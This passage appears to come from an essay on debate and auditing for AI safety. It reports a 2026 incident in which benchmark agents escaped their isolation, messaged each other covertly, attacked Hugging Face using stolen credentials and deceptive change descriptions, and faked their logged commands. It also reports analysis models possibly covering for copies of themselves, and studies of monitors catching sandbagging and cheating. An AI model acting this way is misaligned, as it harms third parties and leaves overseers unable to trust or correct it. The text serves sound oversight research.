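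The value of a test also depends on how confident the judge already is. If the debate had made the judge 99% confident that the system was safe, the judge would accept the system even if it failed the test, so there would be no reason to run the test. Skipping it is reasonable if that confidence is justified, but several experiments found overconfident judges. A persuasive argument can make a judge so overconfident that a useful test seems not worth running. The judge should therefore estimate a test's value using probabilities corrected for past overconfidence.

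### When the record is too large to read

Sometimes the evidence exists, but there is too much of it for anyone to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack software through a particular flaw. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the benchmark scored their work.

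METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers tried to establish what had happened. Two worked at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

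The researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit. The model's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, using the same model, reviewed the case and made the account worse by suggesting that the first may have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the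 change.

GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a neutral reader either, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. METR didn't catch it lying in its analysis but couldn't rule out that it had lied.

The researchers found a good way to test whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts included a little over 90% of the activity itself. Agents had also faked some of their own logged commands in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly as small experiments.

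Random checks of this kind can measure how much is missing, but they are poor at finding a single decisive message. If one message out of 70,000 settled a question, a sample of 100 would include it about once in 700 attempts. Opposed debaters might do better, because each could search the whole record for the passages that best support its side, and people would read only those passages and the text around them. METR didn't try this, but its experience with the second analysis agent suggests that the debaters should be different models, preferably ones that weren't involved in the incident.

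Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models detect misconduct that people have already labelled in agents' logs. Catching more misconduct meant raising more false alarms. With the threshold set so that 5% of innocent logs raised an alarm, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities.

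Suppose 20 of 1,000 logs show an agent hiding its abilities. At those rates, a model would flag 16 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so about three in four flags would be false. Hall and Thompson conclude that such models are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not when it is important to catch nearly every case. In a debate, the judge could use a flag to decide where to look, but somebody would still have to read the log.

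Even complete transcripts show only what the agents did. Finding out whether they would do it again under other conditions requires new experiments. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so METR couldn't run such experiments on it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations.
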